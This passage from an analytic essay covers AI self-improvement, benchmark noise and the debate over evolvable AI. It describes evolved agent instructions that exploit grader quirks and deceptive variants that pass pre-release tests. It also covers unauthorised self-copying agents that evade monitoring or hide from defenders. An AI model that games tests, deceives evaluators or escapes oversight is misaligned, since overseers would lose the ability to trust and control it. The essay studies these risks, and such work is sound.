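Over many rounds, the errors add up and can look like steady progress. In sixteen runs on the command-line tasks, the methods' own recorded scores rose by 7 to 9 points. When Zeng and colleagues retested every version eight times per task, they found true changes ranging from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

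The same noise affects published comparisons. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method typically beat its strongest rival by 3.4 points. The number of runs of each method needed to detect a true difference of Δ points reliably is about

N = 15.7 × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation from testing the same agent again, and τ is the standard deviation in true quality between separate runs of the same method. On the command-line tasks, a difference of 3.4 points requires about 23 runs. Only 6 of the 171 results averaged over more than one.

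Some methods had reported gains of 10 to 40 points, far too large for noise to explain. To find the cause, the researchers picked the one sentence in the evolved instructions that seemed most responsible and added it to the original agent. That sentence alone typically recovered 90 percent of the gain. It was usually an instruction for satisfying a quirk of the test, such as a grader that accepts only one way of writing the answer. After the researchers repaired the tests, the typical gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

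This counts against the idea that harder selection will speed up progress. When scores are noisy and the true differences are small, keeping only the top 1 percent mostly keeps the luckiest agents. Only big changes stand out from the noise, and a trick that raises scores on every task at once has a bigger effect than most real improvements.

The study tested selection between candidates on only one benchmark, and it didn't cover changes to a model's weights or systems like AlphaEvolve. A program that multiplies matrices gives the same answer every time, so a small improvement is easy to confirm. This may be why evolving solutions has produced more solid results than evolving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine probably did better than most evolved agents, since its gains carried over to a different benchmark, which shouldn't happen with a trick aimed at one grader.

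### Gains in the program and gains in the model

AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents all left their language models unchanged. They improved the program around the model, or a program that the model wrote. A better program around the model can bring out a lot of ability that the model already has. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task on 20 percent of its attempts. A program that makes three independent attempts and always recognises a correct one will solve 49 percent of these tasks, because 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Real attempts are not fully independent and no judge is perfect, so the real gain is smaller. Extra attempts don't help if the model never solves the task.

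The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers put other language models into the program they had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Language model | Original program | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved program helped every model, so its improvements weren't specific to one of them, but it added 10 points for one and 40 for another. Replacing Claude 3.5 with its successor made no real difference in the original program and added almost 10 points in the evolved one. It therefore makes little sense to divide a score exactly between the program and the model, because each limits what the other can contribute. A new model could also produce a sudden rise when added to a program that can make use of it, even if neither change would have done much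 alone.

Training can also transfer gains from the program into the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between improving the program and training the model. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, first searched for good ways to divide a research task among copies of itself. It ran each plan, kept it if it beat the best so far, and proposed another. The researchers then collected records of the model working under its best plans, removed the plans from the instructions, and fine-tuned the model on what remained. The fine-tuned model started the next cycle.

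The fine-tuned models learned to work this way without a plan. The original model handed work to another copy of itself in 1 of 110 trials. That number rose to 48 after one cycle and 87 after two.

The researchers also separated the two kinds of gain by pairing either model with either set of plans, and found that both the program and the model had improved. Stronger language models judged which of two results was better. The original model did better with the improved model's plans than with its own 64 percent of the time. When both models used the same improved plans, the improved model won 71 percent of the time.

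On three research tasks kept out of training, the model beat the original 53.9 percent of the time after one cycle and 69.9 percent after two. The second model beat the first by a wider margin than the first had beaten the original. This is consistent with acceleration, but two cycles and three tasks are far too few to establish it. The gains were also confined to certain kinds of work. The model's score on one test of machine-learning research rose from 1.58 to 2.40, but its score on a test of command-line skills fell from 37.3 to 35.2 percent, which could be noise. A general gain in capability should have improved both scores.

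Other researchers apply selection to the training process. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that tries changes to a model's design, training data and learning algorithm. Its best change to one component raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. Both gains are small, and the first is nearly three times larger, not nearly three times faster as New Atlas says. People still chose the purpose and main ideas of each experiment, just as they chose the tests for every other system here.

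Selection on models is slower than selection on programs, because every candidate model has to be trained before anyone can score it. One round of fine-tuning a fairly small model took Lee and colleagues about 19 hours on six processors, not counting the search for plans. A laboratory could test many changes to an agent's code in that time, but those changes would mostly help the agent use what its model has already learned.

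## Jumps on single tests and the overall trend in frontier AI

Since 2024, companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as maths problems and programming exercises. This training changes what the models themselves have learned and works somewhat like selection. Frontier models have since made very fast gains on some tests, but whether any of those gains was a jump depends heavily on the test and on how one draws the earlier trend.

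### Rewarding the attempts that work

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each maths problem. A program marks every answer right or wrong, and training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. As in the nightly laboratory, the attempts differ, a score identifies the better ones, and the next batch resembles those.

A skill can appear suddenly even when every round of training has the same effect on the odds of success. Suppose each round doubles the odds that a model solves some kind of problem. A model that starts with one success in 1,000 attempts will succeed 3 percent of the time after five rounds, 51 percent after ten and 97 percent after fifteen. Its success rate stays close to zero for the first third of the run and then rises steeply.

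The model also has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward. With a 2 percent success rate, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73 percent chance of including at least one success. With a success rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 0.6 percent. The Avida populations had the same difficulty when only EQU earned energy.

However, one model produces all 64 attempts, learns from them and discards them. There are no competing lineages, so a system that is good at coding can't displace one that is good at negotiating. Every attempt also adjusts the same weights, so a habit the model picks up from maths, such as checking its work, may help it write code without any recombination. Frontier models are therefore good evidence about what strong pressure from checkable scores can do, but only indirect evidence about what copying the winning systems can do.

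### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

One of the fastest recent gains was on a set of simple turn-based games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve every game, but frontier models scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. The score depends partly on how many moves a model needs compared with people, so a model that eventually wins by trying everything does badly.

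These are results under the same standard conditions:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| By late July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The best score rose by about 30 points in the first four months and by another 32.5 in the six weeks after that. At the earlier pace, the second gain would have taken a little over four months, so Astra was about three months ahead of the trend. The score was already rising very fast, so this jump is smaller than the steep chart suggests. The estimate is also shaky because the earlier trend is based on only four months of results on a new test.

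Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the program that shows the model each game and passes on its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. A second harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With that harness, Astra scored up to 99.9 percent, and it still scored 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to "none".

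The features help older models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Under the standard harness, Sol lost its earlier reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. The weights were the same in both tests, so the gain came entirely from letting the model keep what it had worked out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises the possibility that better memory could make other abilities start working, and this result is a small example.

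News reports often compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different harnesses, so the comparison combines the effects of a better model and better memory.

People can also build a harness for particular games, and scores achieved that way are weak evidence of the model's own ability. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. In late July, five weeks before Astra, a system named Tycho reached 100 percent on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Astra's result is more impressive because the main test used games that aren't public, and neither of its harnesses was built around particular games.

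ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in frontier capabilities but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work. ARC Prize noticed that frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. With one of the harnesses, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96 percent of levels. So a modest improvement in working out rules could let a model succeed at many games it previously failed, all at once.

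### Does the score create the jump?

Researchers had already argued about such sudden gains in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

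Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates this pattern. Suppose the answer to a problem has ten digits and the model gets no credit unless all ten are right. If it has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, the results look like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
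|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but the second shows almost no progress until the first passes 70 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most reported cases of emergence used strict scoring like this. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the gains became much smoother. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

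Strict scoring is a good explanation of many sudden gains, but those gains can still be harmful. An account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, so the strict score may be the one that matters in practice. A smoother measure can give early warning of a jump in the strict score.

Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tasks, even with smoother scores, models stayed at chance until their general error at predicting text fell below a certain level. But Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that an ability can appear in weaker models after fine-tuning on the task. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal early signs of an ability, much as the right test could have revealed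 the rare citrate eaters in Lenski's flask. They used these results to predict when larger models would gain the ability without fine-tuning.

The strategy game Slay the Spire shows how much scoring matters, because a player has to survive a long series of fights to win. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. Astra won 98 percent of games at that level but only 17 percent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent. Astra could therefore seem to have mastered the game or to still be rather poor at it, depending on which difficulty was tested.

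One way to avoid such thresholds is to track how well models predict text. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in late 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' perplexity during general training and proposed using perplexity to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better, and it usually changes smoothly. But reinforcement learning comes after general training and can greatly improve a model's problem-solving without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity alone could miss the gains that matter most here.

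### The same models on a broad index

A jump in general ability should show up on many tests at once. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates how hard each test is and gives each model one overall score. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other scores can shift by a few points when new results come in.

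According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, at about 14 points a year. Astra fits this line fairly well. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts its initial score at 166, 2 points above Claude Fable 5.1 and 4 above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra doubled the best score on ARC-AGI-3, but it raised the best score on the index by only 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

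Astra's performance was also uneven. Lee reports that it set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, below Fable 5.1's 167. On another combined index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points above Sol.

The next generation repeated the pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the model improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained for, which would suggest some generality. The gain on a coding test was much smaller, from 56.3 to 69.9 percent, and Fable 5.2 came second to a Google model on a test of business tasks.

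No developer has stayed far ahead for long, either. GPT-4 had the best score on the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Competitors would probably have taken longer to match a very large jump by one system, unless they found the same method at about the same time.

### Was o1 a jump?

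The best candidate for a jump on the index came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models in the o1 series. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train these models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The best score on the index rose 6.6 points in 84 days, from 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June to 136.6 for o1-mini.

To turn this into years of progress, divide the gain by the earlier yearly pace, then subtract the 84 days, or 0.23 years, that had passed anyway:

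years ahead of trend = gain / earlier pace − time elapsed

The answer depends on which earlier pace one uses.

| Earlier trend | Points per year | Time needed for 6.6 points | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 2.0 years | 1.8 |
| Longer-run trend | About 8 | 0.8 years | 0.6 |

GPT-4 causes most of the difference. It was so far ahead of earlier models that the best score rose by only about 4 points in the next fifteen months. A trend that starts with GPT-4 includes this slow period but leaves out the big gain just before it. A trend that starts earlier seems fairer because it includes both, but it relies on weaker data. Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

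The score for o1-mini is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of 133.0 to 138.0. o1-mini could have been 0.7 to 2.2 years ahead of the trend at the slower earlier pace, and 0.1 to 0.8 years ahead at the faster pace.

The size of the jump also depends on the end date. The full version of o1 followed in December and scored 142.7, so the best score had risen 12.7 points in about six months. That is 3.3 years ahead of the slower trend or 1.1 years ahead of the faster one. The same index can therefore be used to call o1 a large jump, by comparing the December model with the slower trend, or ordinary progress, by comparing the September model with the faster one.

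After a single jump, progress should continue at its old rate from a higher level. After o1, the index kept climbing at 14 points a year, compared with about 8 in the longer run, so o1 looks more like an early part of a faster trend. Epoch AI dates the speedup to April 2024, several months before o1. It also finds a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024 on a second measure, the length of tasks models can complete. These dates are approximate because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it looks for a single turning point and real accelerations may be more gradual.

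Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the faster trend. Models that don't reason at length before answering have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024. But developers have put much of their effort into reasoning models, so the others might have improved faster with more attention. The tests could also explain part of the trend. People design new tests with current models in mind, and maths and coding problems, which suit reinforcement learning, are among the easiest to turn into tests.

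### How rare are large jumps?

A jump of a year or two ahead of trend would be small by historical standards. AI Impacts finds that advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare on measures people care about. It sees no convincing reason to expect one around the arrival of AGI, though it treats the question as open. It would raise its estimate if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure people had already been trying to improve. The tests used for the o1 release are measures of this kind, since developers compete on them, but even the largest of the four figures is well short of ten years.

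AI Impacts considers several reasons why AGI might be an exception. One is that general intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, so that finding it would bring a huge gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple and valuable things before, and large jumps are still rare. Another is that a developer with one AGI could run a vast number of copies. But this is true of all software, and new software usually replaces many copies of something only slightly worse.

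A third argument is that smooth progress can cross an important threshold. Boats, for example, might improve smoothly for years until one small improvement lets them reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with an example about guns. Suppose a gun that fires at 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as a slightly slower one. Manufacturers would then spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the speed of guns might jump without a jump in their value for money. This reply works only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance. AI developers often can't predict which ability will appear at the next scale of training, so they may reach a valuable threshold without having paid extra for it.

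Critics think AI Impacts underestimates how common jumps are. One informal count of fifty technologies found that about a quarter, including aluminium, printing and radar, had plausibly made a big jump at some point. Some of its examples are doubtful. For instance, it lists a new type of transistor from 1959 as a possible big jump, but the cost of computation kept falling at about the same rate. A jump at some point in a long history also doesn't make one likely in any particular year. If a quarter of technologies had one jump per century, the chance in a given year would be about 0.3 percent.

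A more serious problem for AI is measuring jumps in years of progress at all. At the recent rate, ten years of progress on Epoch's index would be 140 points, seven times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so almost nothing could count as a large jump by that standard. Two years of progress arriving overnight would be a very small jump by historical standards, but it could leave people with far too little time to respond.

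Other achievements have no earlier trend to compare them with. *AI #196* also reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. A problem is either solved or unsolved, so we would have to count AI proofs of comparable difficulty over several years to tell whether AI's mathematical ability had jumped.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

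Past trends would be a poor guide if AI began to speed up its own development. But AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. A break from past trends therefore depends on whether AI's feedback loop is already unusually strong.

The best evidence for a strong loop is how much programming AI agents can now do on their own. Hindustan Times reports that, in an experiment, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. Building AI involves a lot of programming, so this ability should save researchers time. However, this is one example chosen by the company that sells the model, and the model could learn from many existing operating systems.

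Epoch tested six models on a wider range of research work, using 11 tasks based on its staff's own jobs. The models got roughly the information a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well at coding and data analysis but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. None reliably met Epoch's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports the same for all six models in a later test, including the two at the top of the index.

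The remaining human work limits how much faster research can go. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before, which is a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Large gains would require models to choose and interpret experiments too, and running the experiments would still take computer time.

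Epoch's index doesn't clearly show an acceleration since 2024, although models have become far better at programming in that time. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra's first score of 166 in September 2026, the best score rose at about 15 points a year. By late October Epoch had revised Astra's score to 169, which makes the rate almost 18 points a year. That revision changes the rate by as much as any acceleration that might be detectable over a single year.

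AI could also be helping researchers even if the index rises at a steady pace. If each further point is harder to gain than the last, researchers may need to become more productive just to keep the same pace. But developers have been spending much more on computing power, which could explain steady or even faster progress without any feedback from AI. These effects would be easier to separate if developers reported how long comparable research projects took with and without AI help, using the same amount of computing power.

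## The dispute over evolvable AI and control of copying

In every modern AI case so far, people decided what counted as success and which systems to keep. In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that this control may not last. They think current trends may soon produce evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

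Müller and colleagues draw the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings in their paper. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Its programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no score to maximise. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, some programs became parasites that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The neighbours evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Müller and colleagues regard selfish behaviour as the default in any ecosystem that combines copying, inheritance, variation and selection. They think the breeder setting is less likely to end in catastrophe, but they fear it could slide into the ecosystem setting.

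### Natural selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had made a more sweeping argument in 2023. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarise it roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ, and developers copy the features of the successful ones, so natural selection is acting on AI.
2. Natural selection usually favours selfishness. Altruism evolves only in special conditions, such as between relatives or when favours are returned, and these are unlikely to hold for AI systems far more capable than people.
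3. AI generations are very short, so all this could happen quickly.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they don't think it has to produce selfish systems. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent designers choose the changes and the survivors. Dog breeding involves ruthless competition to reproduce, yet it has mostly made dogs friendlier than wolves. If companies and customers prefer obedient AI, competition between companies should likewise favour obedience. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that highly intelligent AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision.

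### Inheriting what a parent learned

Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve much faster than animals could, partly because copies can inherit what their parent learned. For example, an agent that learns to process an unfamiliar kind of invoice can save the method in its notes, and every later copy will have it. Developers can also store a skill in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they attach to a model, and pass it from one model to another. A language model can also search public code for a function it lacks. Müller and colleagues compare this to the way bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance between lineages.

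A mutation with a 1 percent advantage needs about 1,400 generations to spread through a population of 1,000, according to the formula Yudkowsky used for human evolution. But if 1,000 AI agents share a library of notes, a useful method or a harmful habit could reach all of them in a day.

Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that when lineages constantly borrow from each other, the family tree becomes tangled and natural selection weakens. That may be true of selection between whole agents. But the bacteria are a problem for this argument, because sharing genes has helped resistance spread. Selection can still act on a gene or an adapter that many lineages pick up, even if no lineage stays separate for long.

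### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues think thousands of years of breeding never threatened human control because breeders selected for traits that had nothing to do with escaping it. Maize with 20 percent oil, for example, is no harder to keep in a field than maize with 5 percent. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which people rely on to stay in charge. The researchers expect such selection to make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

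Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have made chess programs stronger for decades, and the programs now easily beat the best humans but are no harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that great ability in one area needn't bring any wish to escape, but they are a poor test of the larger worry because they can only choose moves. A coding agent may be able to run commands, read passwords and send messages. Getting around a restriction can help such an agent finish a task, and a fitness function that counts only finished tasks will reward it for doing so. Whether selection for ability weakens control therefore depends on whether higher-scoring agents also tend to be harder to supervise, and neither side offers a measurement of this.

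Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the original paper. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July, in *Reply to Boudry*, that even careful breeding could go wrong. As systems become more complex, they argued, people can judge them only by outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing anything about genes.

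That reassurance is weaker for AI agents because they can do so many tasks. If an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a developer needs about three million test tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure. A popular agent might do that many tasks in a day, whereas a dog with an equally rare fault would probably never show it.

### Many breeders, or none

In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can download and modify a model whose weights are public. Its users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for attacks that work.

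Boudry replies that selection by many independent people still counts as breeding, as when thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and dog breeds without any central programme. Their varied preferences pulled the breeds in many directions, and he argues that similar variety among AI's breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. He admits that people may breed AI for harmful purposes, but attributes that harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution, and compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes.

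The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of control. Suppose a spammer runs many versions of an agent and copies whichever get past email filters. The spammer is a breeder in Boudry's sense, since a person chooses the goal and does the copying. But the spammer is selecting for agents that evade everyone else's controls. Such a population could become quite dangerous while its owner still controlled it.

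Domestication may offer some protection even after an AI escapes human control. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors' breeding limits what they can quickly become. The same might be true of AI that developers first trained to be helpful, although an agent that can rewrite its own instructions is less constrained by its training than a dog is by its breeding.

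### Deception with and without a motive

Müller and colleagues also argue that language models already deceive, making it harder for breeders to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks most of this deception is only apparent, because models learn from human writing and so produce deceptive text where a human character would deceive. For deception to evolve, deceptive agents would have to leave more descendants than honest ones over many generations. He says the opposite happens at present, because developers retrain models they catch deceiving.

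In July, Müller and colleagues replied that it hardly matters whether the deception evolved or was learned, because either way it gives a system leverage over people. They argued that this leverage could help the system gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inherited changes. Boudry responded that a deployed language model has no stake in fooling anyone, since its future copies don't depend on doing so.

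This seems too quick, because a model's future can depend on fooling a test before release. Suppose a developer screens 10,000 variants, 100 of which are deceptive, and removes 90 of those. The deceptive share falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. But if the other ten passed because of some lasting feature of how they behave, their copies will pass too, and repeating the same test will never remove them. Ofria's digital organisms evolved in this way, without any motive, to copy slowly only when they were being tested.

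Boudry's doubts about motives are reasonable, but they don't settle the practical question. Selecting against detected deception favours both honest systems and systems whose deception the test can't detect. The balance depends on how good the test is and how often the developer changes it.

### When containment selects for escape

Both sides agree that feral AI would be hard to eliminate, because removing the easy targets leaves the difficult ones to multiply. Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running and the population doubles every day. Defenders then remove 90 percent of the ordinary copies, but only 10 percent of a kind that starts with ten members and hides better.

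| Day | Ordinary copies | Copies that hide better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 5 | 320 | 189 | 509 |
| 10 | 0 | 3,570 | 3,570 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,270,000 | 1,270,000 |

After five days, the defenders have cut the population by 99.95 percent and may think they have nearly won, but by day twenty there are more copies than at the start, and almost all of them can hide.

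Müller and colleagues conclude that people must keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. In this example, though, the defenders only need to remove more than half of each kind every day, so that no kind can replace its losses. The difficulty is doing this for kinds they haven't seen before.

Boudry expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently. Some computer viruses change their own code to avoid detection, and defenders have kept up with them for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. He notes that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but thinks feral AI would be different because it would face obedient AI working for the defenders.

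The comparison with parasites is good as long as AI needs people to run power stations and replace broken hardware. It would be much weaker for a system that could maintain itself. Müller and colleagues point to cyanobacteria, whose oxygen made much of the Earth hostile to earlier organisms. The cyanobacteria did not intend to harm those organisms, but they also did not need to keep them alive.

### How near, and how cautious?

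In the journal, Boudry mainly objected that his opponents overstate how close the danger is. The April paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward the ecosystem setting, but he points out that people chose its coding benchmarks, which makes it an example of breeding instead. He seems right about that system.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, and say that this opens a path to uncontrolled evolution even though the ability to copy did not itself evolve. But Cadotte (2026) points out in *Evolutionary AI Control* that evidence of Darwinian evolution would also have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. No one in the exchange presents such evidence for AI outside a laboratory.

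The April paper had also asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been domesticated. His opponents replied that they had meant that people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had identified all those routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI will cause trouble.

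The disagreement about timing matters less if society should act whichever side is right. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that because some experts think society could collapse, policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

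Boudry answers that precaution can do harm when it ignores the benefits of a technology. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He acknowledges that even critics of the precautionary principle make an exception for catastrophic risks. But he doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies someone to judge whether a system has goals of its own, which is also a question for biologists and psychologists.

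The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, which already allows for much of Boudry's objection. The objection applies more strongly to the rule about worst outcomes, which could justify almost any restriction. The choice of rule makes no difference to a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Both sides support this ban, and it would restrict little because most uses of AI don't require an agent that spreads by itself. Central control over all copying would be far more restrictive, since it would presumably end the free sharing of open models.

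### An arms race or a threshold

The two sides also differ on the pace of change. Boudry describes an arms race in which attack and defence improve in turn, without a sudden jump. Müller and colleagues think the critical milestone may be a threshold of complexity beyond which evolvable AI can keep evolving greater complexity. They think this threshold may matter more than AGI, and they expect progress to be self-reinforcing.

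Such a threshold could work like the one in a pile of uranium. If each useful change an agent makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9 further useful changes, a chain will average about ten changes, including the first, before it stops. At an average of 1.1, the chain can continue indefinitely. Nobody has measured this average for AI agents in an ecosystem, so the threshold is only a possibility. The nearest evidence comes from the self-modifying coding agents, and their researchers have not shown that the agents' improvement reliably accelerates.

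Boudry's argument against a sudden takeover partly assumes what he needs to show. Defenders can keep up only if their AI is about as capable as the attackers', so a large enough jump on one side would end the arms race. He thinks such a jump is implausible because other evolutionary arms races don't end that way, but none of them involved organisms that could redesign themselves.

His estimates of the selection required are also less reassuring for software than for animals. In one essay he says blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a drive for dominance, and in the other he says millions. At one generation per hour, 5,000 generations take about seven months, while a million take 114 years. Agents that make deliberate changes might need far fewer generations than either estimate.

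Even very fast evolution in an ecosystem might not produce general ability, because selection there favours whatever spreads. Tierra's parasites succeeded by doing less of the work themselves. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread. *Robot Evolution* argues similarly that physical robots could do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence, particularly if they cooperated. So evolvable AI could be dangerous even without the jump to a general system that this kind of selection is supposed to produce.

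However, arms races can sometimes produce more complex abilities. In Avida, competition between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions, and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents kept finding new strategies as they competed. A long struggle between feral AI and its hunters might therefore make both more capable, which would give people reason to worry about the hunters too.

### Safe agents in an unsafe population

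Cadotte shows mathematically how a population can become unsafe even though every agent in it passes its own safety check. One of his examples is a coding agent that is allowed to copy itself to split up large tasks. A few copies start spawning outside the authorised system, but monitoring removes them fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorised lineage eventually dies out. The total number of unauthorised copies can still grow without limit, because the authorised population keeps producing new unauthorised lineages.

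In a simple version of this model, the number of unauthorised copies U changes from one generation to the next as

Uₜ₊₁ = mUₜ + εAₜ

where A is the number of authorised agents, ε is the share of them that produce an unauthorised copy, and m is the average number of successors each unauthorised copy leaves. Suppose A is 10,000, ε is 0.1 percent and m is 0.8. The unauthorised population then settles at 50. But if the authorised population grows by 10 percent per generation, there will be about 3,900 unauthorised copies after 50 generations, though neither the agents nor the monitoring got any worse.

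Rules that work separately can also fail when a company switches between them. Imagine two data centres, A and B. Under one rule, each agent in A makes two copies of itself in B, and the system deletes every agent that was already running. The other rule does the same from B to A. If the company uses only one of the rules, all the agents are gone within two generations. If it alternates, starting with the rule that copies agents out of the data centre they are in, the population doubles each generation.

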